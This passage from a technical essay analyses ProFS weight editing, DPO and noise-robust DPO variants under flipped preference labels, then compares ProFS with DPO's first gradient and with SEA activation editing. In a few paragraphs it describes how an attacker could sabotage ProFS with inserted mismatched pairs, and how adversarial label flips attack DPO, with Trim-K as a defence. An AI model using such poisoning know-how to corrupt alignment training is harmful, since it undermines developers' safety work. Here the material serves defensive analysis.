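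A second experiment shows a similar shortfall. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, trained Pythia-2.8B, a model from 2023, on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and flipped up to 30% of the safety labels. They measured the share of answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe. The next table gives the share of DPO's benefit that survived in each experiment, relative to the unmodified model:

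| Flipped pairs | Predicted | GPT-2 medium, toxicity | Pythia-2.8B, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 57% | 77% |
| 20% | 60% | 33% | 43% |
| 30% | 40% | 21% | 26% |
| 40% | 20% | 0% | – |
| 50% | 0% | −33% | – |

It's unclear why training GPT-2 on random labels raised its toxicity by more than 3 points. With random labels, the average update is zero from the start, so training should have almost no effect.

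The shrinking gradient still points the same way on average, so longer training, a higher learning rate or a lower β might recover some of what DPO lost at moderate flip rates. The difference of means also shrinks but keeps its direction on average. A projection uses only that direction, so random flips well below 50% should do little harm when there are enough pairs for the noise to average out. The four-pair example exaggerates the danger because half its labels are wrong and the flips happen to line up with topic.

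### An edit that doesn't use the preference

ProFS is robust to flipped labels because it ignores which text in each pair was preferred. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that flipping 100% of the labels returns ProFS to its original behaviour. Someone who labelled every toxic text as preferred would get the same detoxified model, apart from the small change in μ. With the same labels, DPO would train the model to be toxic.

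In the 50% row, half the labels are flipped at random, so they contain no information about which text is worse, and no method could learn it from them. ProFS instead assumes that the main differences between paired texts are things the model should lose. This is a good assumption for toxicity, and it means a developer with contrasting pairs doesn't need anyone to mark the better text. The developer can check the word lists to see what the edit will remove.

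Uppaal and colleagues also compared ProFS's robustness with that of other methods, under what they call the highest possible noise for each. Toxicity was 88% for DExperts, 54.86% for Toxification Reversal and 28.15% for ProFS. But for DExperts and Toxification Reversal they swapped the toxic and non-toxic models or prompts, which amounts to flipping every label, while for ProFS and DPO they flipped only half the labels. This difference doesn't affect ProFS, which would do equally well with every label flipped, but it means these numbers can't be used to rank the other two methods against DPO.

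Erasing a subspace helps only if the subspace belongs to the bad text alone. In HH-Golden this is doubtful, because GPT-4's preferred answers may have qualities of their own. Suppose each dispreferred answer contains one unit of harmful content, and each preferred answer contains three units of explanation. Every row of *T* is then (1, −3), and the only direction SVD can find is *u* = (0.32, −0.95). This is what the edit does to two value vectors:

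| What the value vector writes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Only harmful content | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.3) |
| Only explanation | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.1) |

The edit removes nine tenths of the explanation but only one tenth of the harmful content. It even makes the second vector write some harmful content. SVD could separate the two qualities if they varied independently from pair to pair, but it would rank explanation first, and an edit with *k* = 2 would remove both. DPO with correct labels would push the two qualities in opposite directions, as the developer wants.

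If the two classes also have similar means in HH-Golden, marking every GPT-4 answer as dispreferred would have produced almost the same model and win rate. The win rate ProFS achieved with HH-Golden therefore can't show that it learned which answers were better. Centring is the only step that depends on which answer is labelled as preferred, because it protects the mean preferred activation. Rerunning the edit with all the labels reversed would show whether that protection matters, and would take very little computation.

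### Errors that are not flips

Sometimes both texts in a pair are polite or both are abusive, so the pair has no real contrast. Its row then contains only noise and incidental differences, which weakens the toxic directions relative to everything else. If pairs 1 and 2 in the example had equal toxicity on both sides, $T^\top T$ would fall from diag(26, 1) to diag(8, 1). Toxicity would still come first, but by a much smaller margin. ProFS evidently tolerates some pairs like these, since the toxicity data include them.

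Pairs that differ strongly in another attribute are more dangerous. SVD works with squared differences, so one extreme row can outweigh many ordinary ones. For instance, a script might match two unrelated texts and add a fifth pair, (0, 6), to the example. $T^\top T$ then becomes diag(26, 37), and an edit with *k* = 1 removes topic instead of toxicity. The difference of means becomes (2, 1.2), which is still mostly toxicity. An attacker who gains nothing by swapping labels could therefore still sabotage ProFS by inserting a few such pairs. Scaling every row to length one before the decomposition limits the damage. In the example, the diagonal entries of $T^\top T$ become about 3.8 for toxicity and 1.2 for topic.

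Annotator bias can affect a ProFS edit if annotators choose which texts enter the dataset, but not if they only rank the two texts of existing pairs, because ProFS doesn't use the rankings. Annotators, or a classifier trained on their judgements, often do choose which texts enter the dataset as toxic. If they tend to mistake a dialect for rudeness, the dispreferred texts will contain more of that dialect. One of the top directions may then encode the dialect, in which case the edit will make the model worse at writing it. Sign invariance doesn't prevent this, because the bias is in the rows themselves. A model trained with DPO would learn the same bias, but with ProFS a developer has a chance of spotting it in the word lists.

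Annotators may also disagree because their tastes differ. Uppaal and colleagues argue that robustness to noise is useful for alignment because preferences are fuzzy and opinions vary. But if 90% of annotators prefer the answer with a joke and 10% prefer the one without, ProFS treats this the same as the reverse, and removes humour if it is among the top directions. A 10% flip rate and a 10% dissenting minority look identical in the data. DPO at least follows the majority in both cases.

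### Versions of DPO for noisy labels

Uppaal and colleagues tested only standard DPO under flips, although researchers had already adapted DPO to noisy labels. Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, added robust DPO (rDPO). Both methods need an assumed flip rate ε below one half. If ℓ is the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and ℓ′ the loss with the two answers swapped, the new losses are

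$$\ell_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell + \varepsilon\,\ell', \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon} .$$

Conservative DPO stops the model from becoming too confident in any one label, but it doesn't correct for flipped labels. It lowers the weight of every pair by ε, so a correctly labeled pair gives a push of 1 − ε − *p*. This equals the average push in standard DPO when a share ε of the labels is flipped. If the labels are noisy, the two reductions combine. With 40% of labels flipped and ε set to 0.4, the average push at the start of training is 0.02, compared with 0.1 for standard DPO.

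Robust DPO (rDPO) instead adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every pair. Each wrong label then does more harm, but correct labels are in the majority and gain more in total. If ε matches the true flip rate, the average push is exactly 1 − *p*, as if there were no flips. However, the push has more random variation. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, for a simplified class of models, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

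Robust DPO would probably not have overtaken ProFS in the GPT-2 experiment. By these factors, 500 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped would be worth about 20 clean pairs, and DPO with 20 clean pairs lowered toxicity by only half a point. Robust DPO would have a better chance with thousands of pairs, where ProFS's need for less data is also a smaller advantage.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. They scored the reviews with a sentiment classifier. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. cDPO scored lower than standard DPO, which fits the arithmetic above. The task was easy, though, because the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, and the errors were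 random flips of the kind rDPO's loss assumes.

Robust DPO did less well on safety data. These are the percentages of unsafe answers that Liu and colleagues measured for Pythia-2.8B, which gave 73.3% before training:

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| cDPO | 60.3 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| rDPO | 57.8 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0 | 19.9 | 24.6 | 32.0 |
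| CompassDPO | 13.0 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

Dr.DPO applies distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against the training data being unrepresentative. Liu and colleagues propose CompassDPO, which looks for suspect pairs during training. After the first 30% of the steps, it mixes the loss for the opposite label into the loss for the few pairs whose labels most contradict what the model has learned so far. It also limits the influence of pairs with very high loss.

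With 30% of the labels flipped, Dr.DPO kept about three quarters of its benefit and CompassDPO kept 85%, compared with about a quarter for standard DPO. But both methods were already far ahead of standard DPO with no added flips, so the flips don't explain most of their lead. The original labels may contain many errors, or standard DPO may have had poor settings. If the settings were poor, that is one more reason to think that the untuned DPO runs in the ProFS paper understate what preference training can do.

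Real labelling errors aren't random, and noise-aware methods are weakest against non-random errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to answer length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped, Dr.DPO did worse than standard DPO, while the paper's own method, GAPO, declined gradually. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces cDPO's single flip rate with a probability that depends on the pair. Other methods look for individual bad labels. According to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), R3M treats wrong labels as rare outliers, and PerpCorrect finds and corrects them by comparing the perplexity of the two answers.

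In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), weighting pairs by their apparent reliability gave a relative error 0.026 lower than rDPO's when labels were flipped at random, and 0.030 lower when the flips depended on features of the pair. When the flips were clear-cut, one setting of the method reversed between 27% and 85% of them and discarded at most 0.05% of the correct comparisons. However, the researchers tuned every method on clean validation data, which a developer with unreliable labels may not have.

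An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more harm than random errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies such attacks on models in which an answer's log-probability is linear in fixed features, apart from a normalising constant. In these models, flipping a label changes the pair's gradient by $\beta v_i$, where $v_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features. The size of this change doesn't depend on the stage of training or on which answer won, so a developer can compute it before training. The paper's Trim-K method drops the *K* pairs with the largest possible effect and runs DPO on the rest.

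Like ProFS, the Trim-K defence uses the size of a difference and ignores its sign. But Trim-K discards the pairs with the most contrast, whereas SVD gives them the most influence. Yang and colleagues found that trimming helps most when the flipped labels are concentrated in those pairs. When they aren't, the developer loses informative data for little gain.

### A fair test

No published study seems to compare ProFS with any of these methods when labels are flipped. A fair test could use Qwen3-8B, which already has toxicity results for both ProFS and DPO. It could train or edit the model with 500 and with 10,000 pairs, since rDPO needs the larger number. The baselines should include standard DPO, rDPO, Dr.DPO and CompassDPO. Each method should get the same number of tuning runs and the same held-out pairs, with the same share of flips. Besides random flips, the test should include flips that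 depend on length, pairs without contrast and a few badly mismatched pairs.

It would also help to run the ProFS edit with the difference of means instead of the singular vectors, keeping the layers and centring the same. If this version held up equally well with 20% or 30% of labels flipped, the robustness would come from the projection rather than SVD. All methods should also be tested with every label reversed, both on toxicity pairs and on pairs whose preferred answers have distinctive qualities of their own. This would show developers how much each method depends on the labels and how much that dependence helps when the labels are right.

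Another baseline would use SVD to correct the labels before running DPO, which would give DPO the same advantage that ProFS has. The sign of each pair's dot product with the top singular vector, $t_i\cdot v_1$, shows which pairs have opposite orientations. In the flipped example, the four dot products are −3, 3, −2 and 2, so pairs 1 and 3 have the opposite orientation to pairs 2 and 4. A developer can use one trusted pair or the word list to determine which orientation is right, then flip the labels that disagree with it. If DPO recovered most of its benefit this way, a developer could clean the labels with SVD and still train on the preference itself.

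## Whether the weight edit is a denoised DPO step

Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step, even though DPO depends on every label and ProFS depends on almost none. They argue that DPO's first gradient already contains the toxic directions, mixed with other material, and that SVD extracts them. They support this claim with a derivation for a very simple model and with measurements on GPT-2.

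### The first gradient in a one-layer model

The simple model has one matrix *W* between an activation *x* and the output embeddings. It gives the next token *y*, with output embedding $e_y$, the probability

$$\pi_W(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(e_y^\top W x)}{Z(x)},$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the sum of the numerator over the whole vocabulary. In pair *i*, let $e_{d,i}$ be the embedding of the token that follows the dispreferred activation $d_i$, and $e_{p,i}$ the embedding of the one that follows $p_i$. Leaving *Z* aside for a moment, the gradient of the DPO loss at the start of training is

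$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L} = \frac{\beta}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(e_{d,i}\,d_i^\top - e_{p,i}\,p_i^\top\right).$$

Each product is a matrix whose left factor relates to the output of *W* and whose right factor relates to the input to *W*. Training moves against the gradient, so it makes the dispreferred token less likely after $d_i$ and the preferred token more likely after $p_i$.

Uppaal and colleagues omit the 2 in the denominator. The 2 comes from the weight of one half that every pair has before training, which *P²-DPO* (2026) includes in its version of the gradient. Doubling the learning rate would cancel this factor, so the omission doesn't affect the argument. The appendix also has a sign error. It uses plus for toxic text but keeps the form of DPO's loss in which plus means preferred, so the printed step would make the model more toxic. Swapping the two labels fixes this.

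The treatment of *Z* matters more. The exact gradient of a log probability is

$$\nabla_W\log\pi_W(y\mid x) = \left(e_y - \bar e(x)\right)x^\top,$$

where $\bar e(x)$ is the average of all output embeddings, weighted by their current probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the same correction for the scores of individual tokens. Uppaal and colleagues say that the normalising constants cancel between the two sides of a pair. They do cancel if both tokens follow the same activation, but then $d_i$ and $p_i$ are identical and there is no toxic difference between them to find. If the activations differ, the constants stay. *MetaSteer* (2026) is more careful about a similar formula, and notes that for longer answers it holds exactly only at the position where the two answers first diverge.

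The gap is easy to repair by reading each *e* in the gradient as the token's embedding minus the average embedding under the model's predicted distribution. The rest of the argument then holds.

### Adding the factor model

Now substitute the factor model that justified ProFS, with $c_i$ for the context that the two texts share. Pair *i* contributes

$$\underbrace{(a_ie_{d,i}-a_i'e_{p,i})\,\mu^\top}_{\text{corpus mean}} + \underbrace{e_{d,i}(Bf_i)^\top}_{\text{toxic}} + \underbrace{(e_{d,i}-e_{p,i})\,c_i^\top}_{\text{context}} + \underbrace{e_{d,i}u_i^\top - e_{p,i}u_i'^\top}_{\text{noise}} .$$

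So the first DPO gradient contains the toxic directions in *B*, along with three kinds of unwanted material. DPO averages all of this over the pairs and moves the weights along that average. ProFS denoises the step in the sense that it keeps only the *k* strongest directions of the centred differences.

The context term deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. Context cancels in the difference matrix but not in the gradient, because the two texts multiply it by different embeddings. Take two axes, toxicity and context, with $d$ = (2, 1), $p$ = (0, 1), $e_d$ = (1, 0) and $e_p$ = (0, 1). The difference of the activations is (2, 0), which is pure toxicity, while the gradient term is

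$$e_dd^\top - e_pp^\top = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose second column is all context. Uppaal and colleagues describe the gradient as a noisy mixture of *B* and μ, which leaves out a term of their own expansion. Over many pairs the context may average out, provided that the choice of next token has little to do with the topic. That seems doubtful for language.

### How accurately SVD finds the subspace

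SVD has noise to deal with too. If *F* is the matrix with rows $f_i$, the centred difference matrix is the toxic signal $F(B^*)^\top$ plus a noise matrix *G*. Let *P* be the projection that ProFS computes and $P^*$ the projection onto the true centred toxic subspace. Then

$$\lVert P-P^*\rVert \le \frac{C_k\,\lVert G\rVert}{\sigma_k\!\left(F(B^*)^\top\right)},$$

where the double bars denote a matrix's largest singular value and $C_k$ is a constant. For *k* = 1 the left side is the sine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one. The denominator is the strength of the weakest toxic direction, so one faint direction among the *k* can spoil the guarantee for all of them.

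The bound rests on two classical results, by Davis and Kahan (1970) for symmetric matrices and by Wedin (1972) for matrices of any shape. Both show that only noise that is large compared with the gap between the kept and discarded singular values can rotate a subspace far. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a simple version of Wedin's theorem with a constant of 2. Comparing it with the full version shows that it holds when the noise is below about 29% of the gap.

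To see how the error depends on the amount of data, Uppaal and colleagues take *k* = 1 and noise that is independent and standard normal in every entry. The size of *G* is then roughly $\sqrt N+\sqrt D$. If each pair carries about one unit of toxicity, and the toxic direction has about one unit in each coordinate, the signal has size $\sqrt{ND}$ and the bound becomes

$$C\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\right).$$

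For GPT-2 medium, with *D* = 1,024 and *C* set to 1, this gives:

| Pairs | Bound | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 29° |
| 50 | 0.17 | 10° |
| 500 | 0.08 | 4° |
| Unlimited | 0.03 | 2° |

With the constant of 2, the values for 50 and 500 pairs are 0.35 and 0.15, and five pairs are too few for the simple version to apply. The assumed signal strength is also generous, and a toxic direction a quarter as strong would make every bound four times as large. The table therefore shows how the error shrinks as pairs are added, but it doesn't show how large the error is in a real model.

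More pairs cannot remove the $1/\sqrt D$ term from this bound, but the term is probably an artefact of Wedin's theorem, which uses a single number to bound the errors in both the left and right singular vectors. ProFS uses only the right ones. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (Cai and Zhang, 2016) bounds the two errors separately. For random noise in a matrix with far fewer rows than columns and a strong enough signal, the right error is proportional to $\sqrt D$ divided by the signal, and the left error to $\sqrt N$ divided by the signal. With a signal of $\sqrt{ND}$, the error is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ for the toxic direction and $1/\sqrt D$ for the estimate of how toxic each pair is, which ProFS does not need.

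There is a real floor, but it comes from the noise not being equal in all directions. Suppose toxicity contributes 4 to the average of $t_it_i^\top$ along the first axis, and incidental differences have a variance of 1 along both axes with a covariance of 0.5. However many pairs one collects, the average approaches

$$\begin{pmatrix}5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose top direction lies 7 degrees away from toxicity.

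The bound also doesn't show that SVD needs less data than averaging, although Uppaal and colleagues explain DPO's lower sample efficiency this way. Under the same assumptions, the difference of means consists of a toxic part of length $\sqrt D$ and averaged noise of length $\sqrt{D/N}$, so its relative error is also $1/\sqrt N$. Averaging is therefore as good as SVD when the labels are correct and there is one toxic direction. SVD does better when labels are wrong or there are several directions. DPO's almost complete failure with 50 pairs must have another cause, such as the extra terms in its gradient or, more simply, steps that were too small or too few.

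### Reading and writing toxic content

A more basic problem is that the derivation leads to a different edit from the one ProFS makes. In the gradient, *B* is in the right-hand factor, so it describes the input to *W*. Removing it there would give *W*(*I* − *P*), which removes toxic content from the layer's input. ProFS computes (*I* − *P*)*W*, which removes toxic content from the layer's output, and the appendix doesn't explain the switch.

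The two edits behave quite differently. With toxicity on the first axis,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W(I-P) = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-P)W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Given the harmless input (0, 1), the original layer outputs (2, 1), which includes two units of toxicity. The first edit leaves that output unchanged, and the second reduces it to (0, 1). The mismatch is more obvious in a real transformer, where the value matrix takes its input from the block's neurons rather than the residual stream. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 of these neurons in each layer, so a projection built from vectors of 1,024 numbers doesn't fit on the input side.

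What would join the two halves of the argument is an extra assumption, that the output embeddings of toxic tokens lie near the same subspace as the toxic part of the activations. Then the left-hand factors $e_{d,i}$ contain the toxic directions as well, and a DPO step does reduce what *W* writes along them. In the two-axis example this holds, since $e_d$ lies on the toxic axis and the top row of the gradient is (2, 1). If the embeddings were instead $e_d$ = (0, 1) and $e_p$ = (0, −1), the gradient term would be

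$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the step would not touch the toxic row at all.

The assumption is plausible. An activation that follows abusive text tends to predict more abusive words, and near the last layer it must resemble those words' output embeddings to do so. The word lists also support the assumption, since swear words rank first for the top directions. But a word can rank first without its embedding closely matching the direction. For example, an embedding of length one whose dot product with the direction is 0.3 has only 9% of its squared length along that direction.

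### The gradient measured in GPT-2

Uppaal and colleagues went on to compute the real first-step gradient of GPT-2's value matrices, which avoids the simplified model altogether. For the gradient *H* of a given layer, they measured

$$\frac{\lVert PH\rVert_F}{\lVert H\rVert_F},$$

the proportion of the gradient's length that lies in the toxic subspace found by ProFS. They used 8, 32 and 128 pairs and, for comparison, replaced *H* with random matrices. For two directions out of 1,024, a random matrix should score about $\sqrt{2/1024}$ = 0.04.

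They found the real gradients "substantially correlated" with the toxic subspace, and more strongly in later layers and with more pairs. Because *P* multiplies from the left here, on the side that ProFS edits, the experiment directly tests the extra assumption, which holds at least in part. The rise towards the last layer is expected, because the gradient there passes through fewer layers on its way back from the output embeddings.

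It is less clear how well this result supports the denoising claim, which holds that the part of the gradient outside the subspace is noise. The score is a ratio of lengths, so a score of 0.3 would leave 91% of the gradient's squared length outside the subspace. If that part is random noise, averaging over 128 pairs instead of 8 should shrink it by a factor of four, and the observed increase in the score is consistent with this. But the gradient may also have a stable part outside the subspace that more pairs would not remove, and 128 pairs are too few to tell whether the score levels off well below 1.

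The random matrix is also an easy baseline to beat. Gradients and activations in a language model concentrate in a limited number of directions, so the gradient of almost any training objective could overlap with *P* more than a random matrix does. A harder control would use the DPO gradient for a different preference, such as formal over casual answers, or measure the toxicity gradient's overlap with the third to tenth singular directions.

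### Effects across layers

A second experiment compares ProFS with a finished DPO model rather than with the first DPO step. Starting from the original GPT-2, Uppaal and colleagues replaced layers 11 to *L* with those of a DPO-trained model, for every *L* from 11 to 24, and tracked the tokens whose probabilities changed most. They then did the same with ProFS edits. Under both methods, toxic tokens became less likely and frequent tokens more likely, each additional layer increased the effect, and single-layer effects were nearly additive. ProFS acted more strongly in the later layers.

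This similarity is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Any two methods that suppress swear words will raise the probabilities of other tokens, because probabilities must sum to one, and the most frequent tokens are the most likely to gain. Any small change to the weights should also have nearly additive effects, because the interactions between small changes are even smaller. Near-additivity is informative about ProFS, which removes a component entirely, but for DPO it mostly confirms that training changed the weights very little.

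### A step compared with a projection

Even if DPO's first gradient lay entirely in the toxic subspace, a DPO step would differ from a projection. A gradient step can increase or decrease a component in that subspace, and a larger learning rate makes the change larger, so the step can take the component past zero. A projection sets the component to zero whatever its sign or size, and applying it again changes nothing. In the earlier four-pair example, ProFS changed a value vector's component on the toxic axis from −1 to 0, whereas a DPO step that lowers toxicity could change it to −1.1.

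ProFS is exactly one gradient step on the loss $\tfrac12\lVert PW\rVert_F^2$, which penalises everything the layer writes in the subspace. The gradient of this loss is *PW*, so a step with a learning rate of 1 gives *W* − *PW*. This loss is much closer to the training penalty that Bordia and Bowman used against gender bias than to DPO. ProFS uses the preference pairs only to help choose *P*.

DPO also takes many steps. After the first one, the pairs no longer have equal weights, and the activations reaching each layer have shifted because the layers below it have changed. Common optimisers don't follow the raw gradient exactly. RMSprop, for example, divides each entry of the gradient by a running average of its recent size, so even the first update isn't proportional to *H*.

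Other recent work likens DPO to adding a vector. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as perturbing the activations with a steering vector. *MetaSteer* approximates DPO's effect on the final activation, for a fixed pair of candidate tokens, as adding a constant vector. A constant shift has a sign and a size, like a gradient step. If this is right, the training-free method closest to DPO is steering with the difference of means, not a projection found by SVD.

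### How DPO reduces toxicity in practice

The most detailed evidence on what DPO does inside a model comes from *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024; published at EMNLP 2025). The paper tests an earlier suggestion, from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, that DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons, meaning MLP neurons whose value vectors promote toxic words. Yang and colleagues trained four models with DPO on all 24,576 toxicity pairs. For each model, they trained a linear toxicity probe on the last layer and picked the 256 value vectors closest to it. They then used activation patching to set the outputs of those neurons in the original model to their average values after DPO.

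The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons wrote less along the toxic direction after DPO, and the others wrote more.

Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that wrote less into four groups, by whether the value vector points with or against the probe and whether the neuron's output was positive or negative before training. They report that toxic-aligned neurons fell in activation and anti-toxic ones rose. With nearly unchanged value vectors, this follows from how they defined the groups and isn't a separate finding. Patching all four groups is the more informative test:

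| Toxicity, from 0 to 1 | Unedited | DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | Activation edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

The last column shows an edit that imitates DPO without training. It takes the 55% of neurons most aligned with or against the probe and raises or lowers each one's output by 1%, whichever moves the stream away from toxicity. The edited models were less toxic than the DPO models in three cases and equally toxic in Llama's. Their perplexity was also lower, most clearly in Llama, where DPO about doubled it and the edit raised it by 2%. But they did worse than the DPO models at reproducing Wikipedia sentences, with F1 scores (a measure of word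 overlap) of 0.196 against 0.221 in Llama. Editing 60% of the neurons made all four models less toxic than their DPO versions but lowered F1 slightly more.

Some of this evidence supports the analogy. Acting on many neurons along a fixed toxicity direction is enough to match or beat DPO, and ProFS also edits every value vector in its layers instead of searching for toxic neurons. A second version of the edit supports the extra assumption about embeddings. In this version, Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with the average embedding of five swear words minus that of five friendly words. When applied to 60% of the neurons, it produced lower toxicity than DPO in Gemma and Mistral and slightly higher toxicity in the other two models.

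Some evidence also supports the denoising idea. Nearly half of the neurons moved the wrong way during DPO, and patching in only those changes raised GPT-2's toxicity from 0.545 to 0.853. The four-group patch, which leaves them out, outperformed DPO itself in GPT-2 and Mistral. This is less surprising given that the patch keeps the neurons that turned out to help. The size of a neuron's shift also barely correlated with its value vector's toxicity, at 0.004 or less in every model. DPO's changes to individual neurons look mostly random, with a small useful bias that adds up over hundreds of thousands of them.

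ProFS resembles DPO less closely in its mechanism. The four-group patch reproduces most or all of DPO's effect by changing only how strongly the neurons fire, not their value vectors. ProFS instead changes the value vectors and leaves the keys alone. Part of DPO's effect also comes from strengthening the contribution of anti-toxic neurons. These exist in all four models, and the tokens their value vectors suppress most include swear words. ProFS removes their contribution along with the toxic one.

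Yang and colleagues found that the value vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals after DPO. ProFS edits these vectors directly, but it also changes most of them very little. Its projection brings the cosine below 0.99 only if the vector's component in the subspace is more than 14% of its length, and for a typical value vector in GPT-2 that component would be about 4% by chance. Only the most toxic value vectors change much more under ProFS than under DPO.

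Toxicity may need more than one direction, as ProFS assumes. Yang and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 by applying SVD to the 128 most toxic value vectors, which gave three directions, for strong curses, mild insults and sexual terms. They then abandoned the subspace because 74.7% of all value vectors pointed along one of these directions and against another, and 74.3% of neurons wrote less along one after DPO and more along another. Chance predicts about the same figures, since three independent coin flips fail to all match 75% of the time. So the result doesn't count against a toxic subspace, although Yang and colleagues treat it as a complication. It again suggests that DPO's effect on any single neuron is close to random, and that its direction is visible only in the sum over neurons.

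The study also changes how DPO compares with ProFS. DPO cut toxicity by 61% in GPT-2 and 62% in Mistral here, against 24% and 14% when Uppaal and colleagues trained with 2,000 pairs. ProFS cut it by 44% and 28%. The generation settings differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but with twelve times the data and a penalty tuned for each model, DPO seems to reduce toxicity more than ProFS does. DPO raised perplexity slightly less than ProFS in GPT-2 (7% against 9%) but much more in Mistral (28% against 7%). DPO's large improvement with more data is consistent with the idea that its gradient is noisy and needs averaging. It also means that full training reaches weights that a single denoised step doesn't.

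One could test the denoising claim directly by splitting the real first DPO gradient *H* into *PH* and (*I* − *P*)*H*, scaling both parts to the same length, and applying each separately to the value matrices. If (*I* − *P*)*H* is only noise, *PH* should produce nearly all of the fall in toxicity, and (*I* − *P*)*H* should only raise perplexity. Uppaal and colleagues don't report this experiment, although they had already computed the matrices it requires.

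## Editing activations with cross-covariance

SEA (Spectral Editing of Activations) removes some directions and strengthens others, whereas ProFS only removes directions. Choosing which directions to strengthen requires knowing which answer in each pair is preferred.

### The procedure

Qiu and colleagues edit the output of each MLP block before the model adds it to the residual stream. For every layer they want to edit, they do the following:

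1. Run each prompt through the model three times: alone, with the preferred answer and with the dispreferred answer. Record the MLP output at the last token each time. This gives the neutral activation $n_i$, the preferred $p_i$ and the dispreferred $d_i$.
2. Form the two cross-covariance matrices defined earlier, $\Omega_p$ from the neutral and preferred activations and $\Omega_d$ from the neutral and dispreferred ones.
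3. Take the SVD of each matrix and use the left singular vectors, which are directions in the space of the neutral activations.
4. For each matrix, find the smallest number of top directions whose squared singular values make up at least a share *K* of the total. Keep those directions of $\Omega_p$ as the columns of $U_p$. For $\Omega_d$, discard them and keep all the others as the columns of $U_d$.
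5. During inference, take the MLP output *z* of every token in the last *L* layers and compute $s = U_pU_p^\top z + U_dU_d^\top z$.
6. Rescale each coordinate of *s* so that its overall size matches the original.

For coordinate *j* of token τ, the rescaling is

$$\hat z_{\tau j} = s_{\tau j}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{\tau'} z_{\tau' j}^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_{\tau'} s_{\tau' j}^2}},$$

where the sums run over all tokens of the prompt and the answer.

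The index range printed in step 4 of the paper is off by one. If the top *k* directions of $\Omega_d$ reach the share *K*, the range keeps directions *k* to *D*, although direction *k* should be discarded. Elsewhere, Qiu and colleagues describe this projection as retaining the remaining 1 − *K*, which excludes direction *k*. The extra direction has little effect in a real model but determines the result in a small example.

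### Two tokens worked through

Take three perpendicular directions, $a = (1,0,0)$, $t = (0,1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $u = (0,1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Let $\Omega_p$ have singular values 6, 3 and 0.5 on $a$, $t$ and $u$, and let $\Omega_d$ have 6, 0.5 and 3 on the same directions. Direction $a$ represents something both kinds of answer share, such as the subject of the question. Direction $t$ is associated with the preferred answers and $u$ with the dispreferred ones.

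The squared singular values are 36, 9 and 0.25. The first accounts for 79.6% of the total and the first two for 99.4%, so *K* = 99% selects two directions in each matrix. SEA keeps *a* and *t* from $\Omega_p$. It discards *a* and *u* from $\Omega_d$ and keeps only *t*. For a text with two tokens, the edit gives:

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 1, 3) |
| Projected onto *a* and *t* | (4, 1, 1) | (4, 2, 2) |
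| Projected onto *t* | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 2) |
| Sum | (4, 2, 2) | (4, 4, 4) |
| After rescaling | (4, 1, 1.34) | (4, 2, 2.68) |

In the sum, the component along *a* is unchanged, the one along *t* has doubled and the one along *u* is zero. Rescaling then brings back part of the *u* component. It multiplies the three coordinates by 1, 0.5 and 0.67, and because the last two factors differ, a vector along *t* no longer has equal second and third coordinates. The second token's component along *u* goes from −1.41 to −0.48, about a third of its original size. The first token's goes from +1.41 to −0.24, which is small but has the opposite sign.

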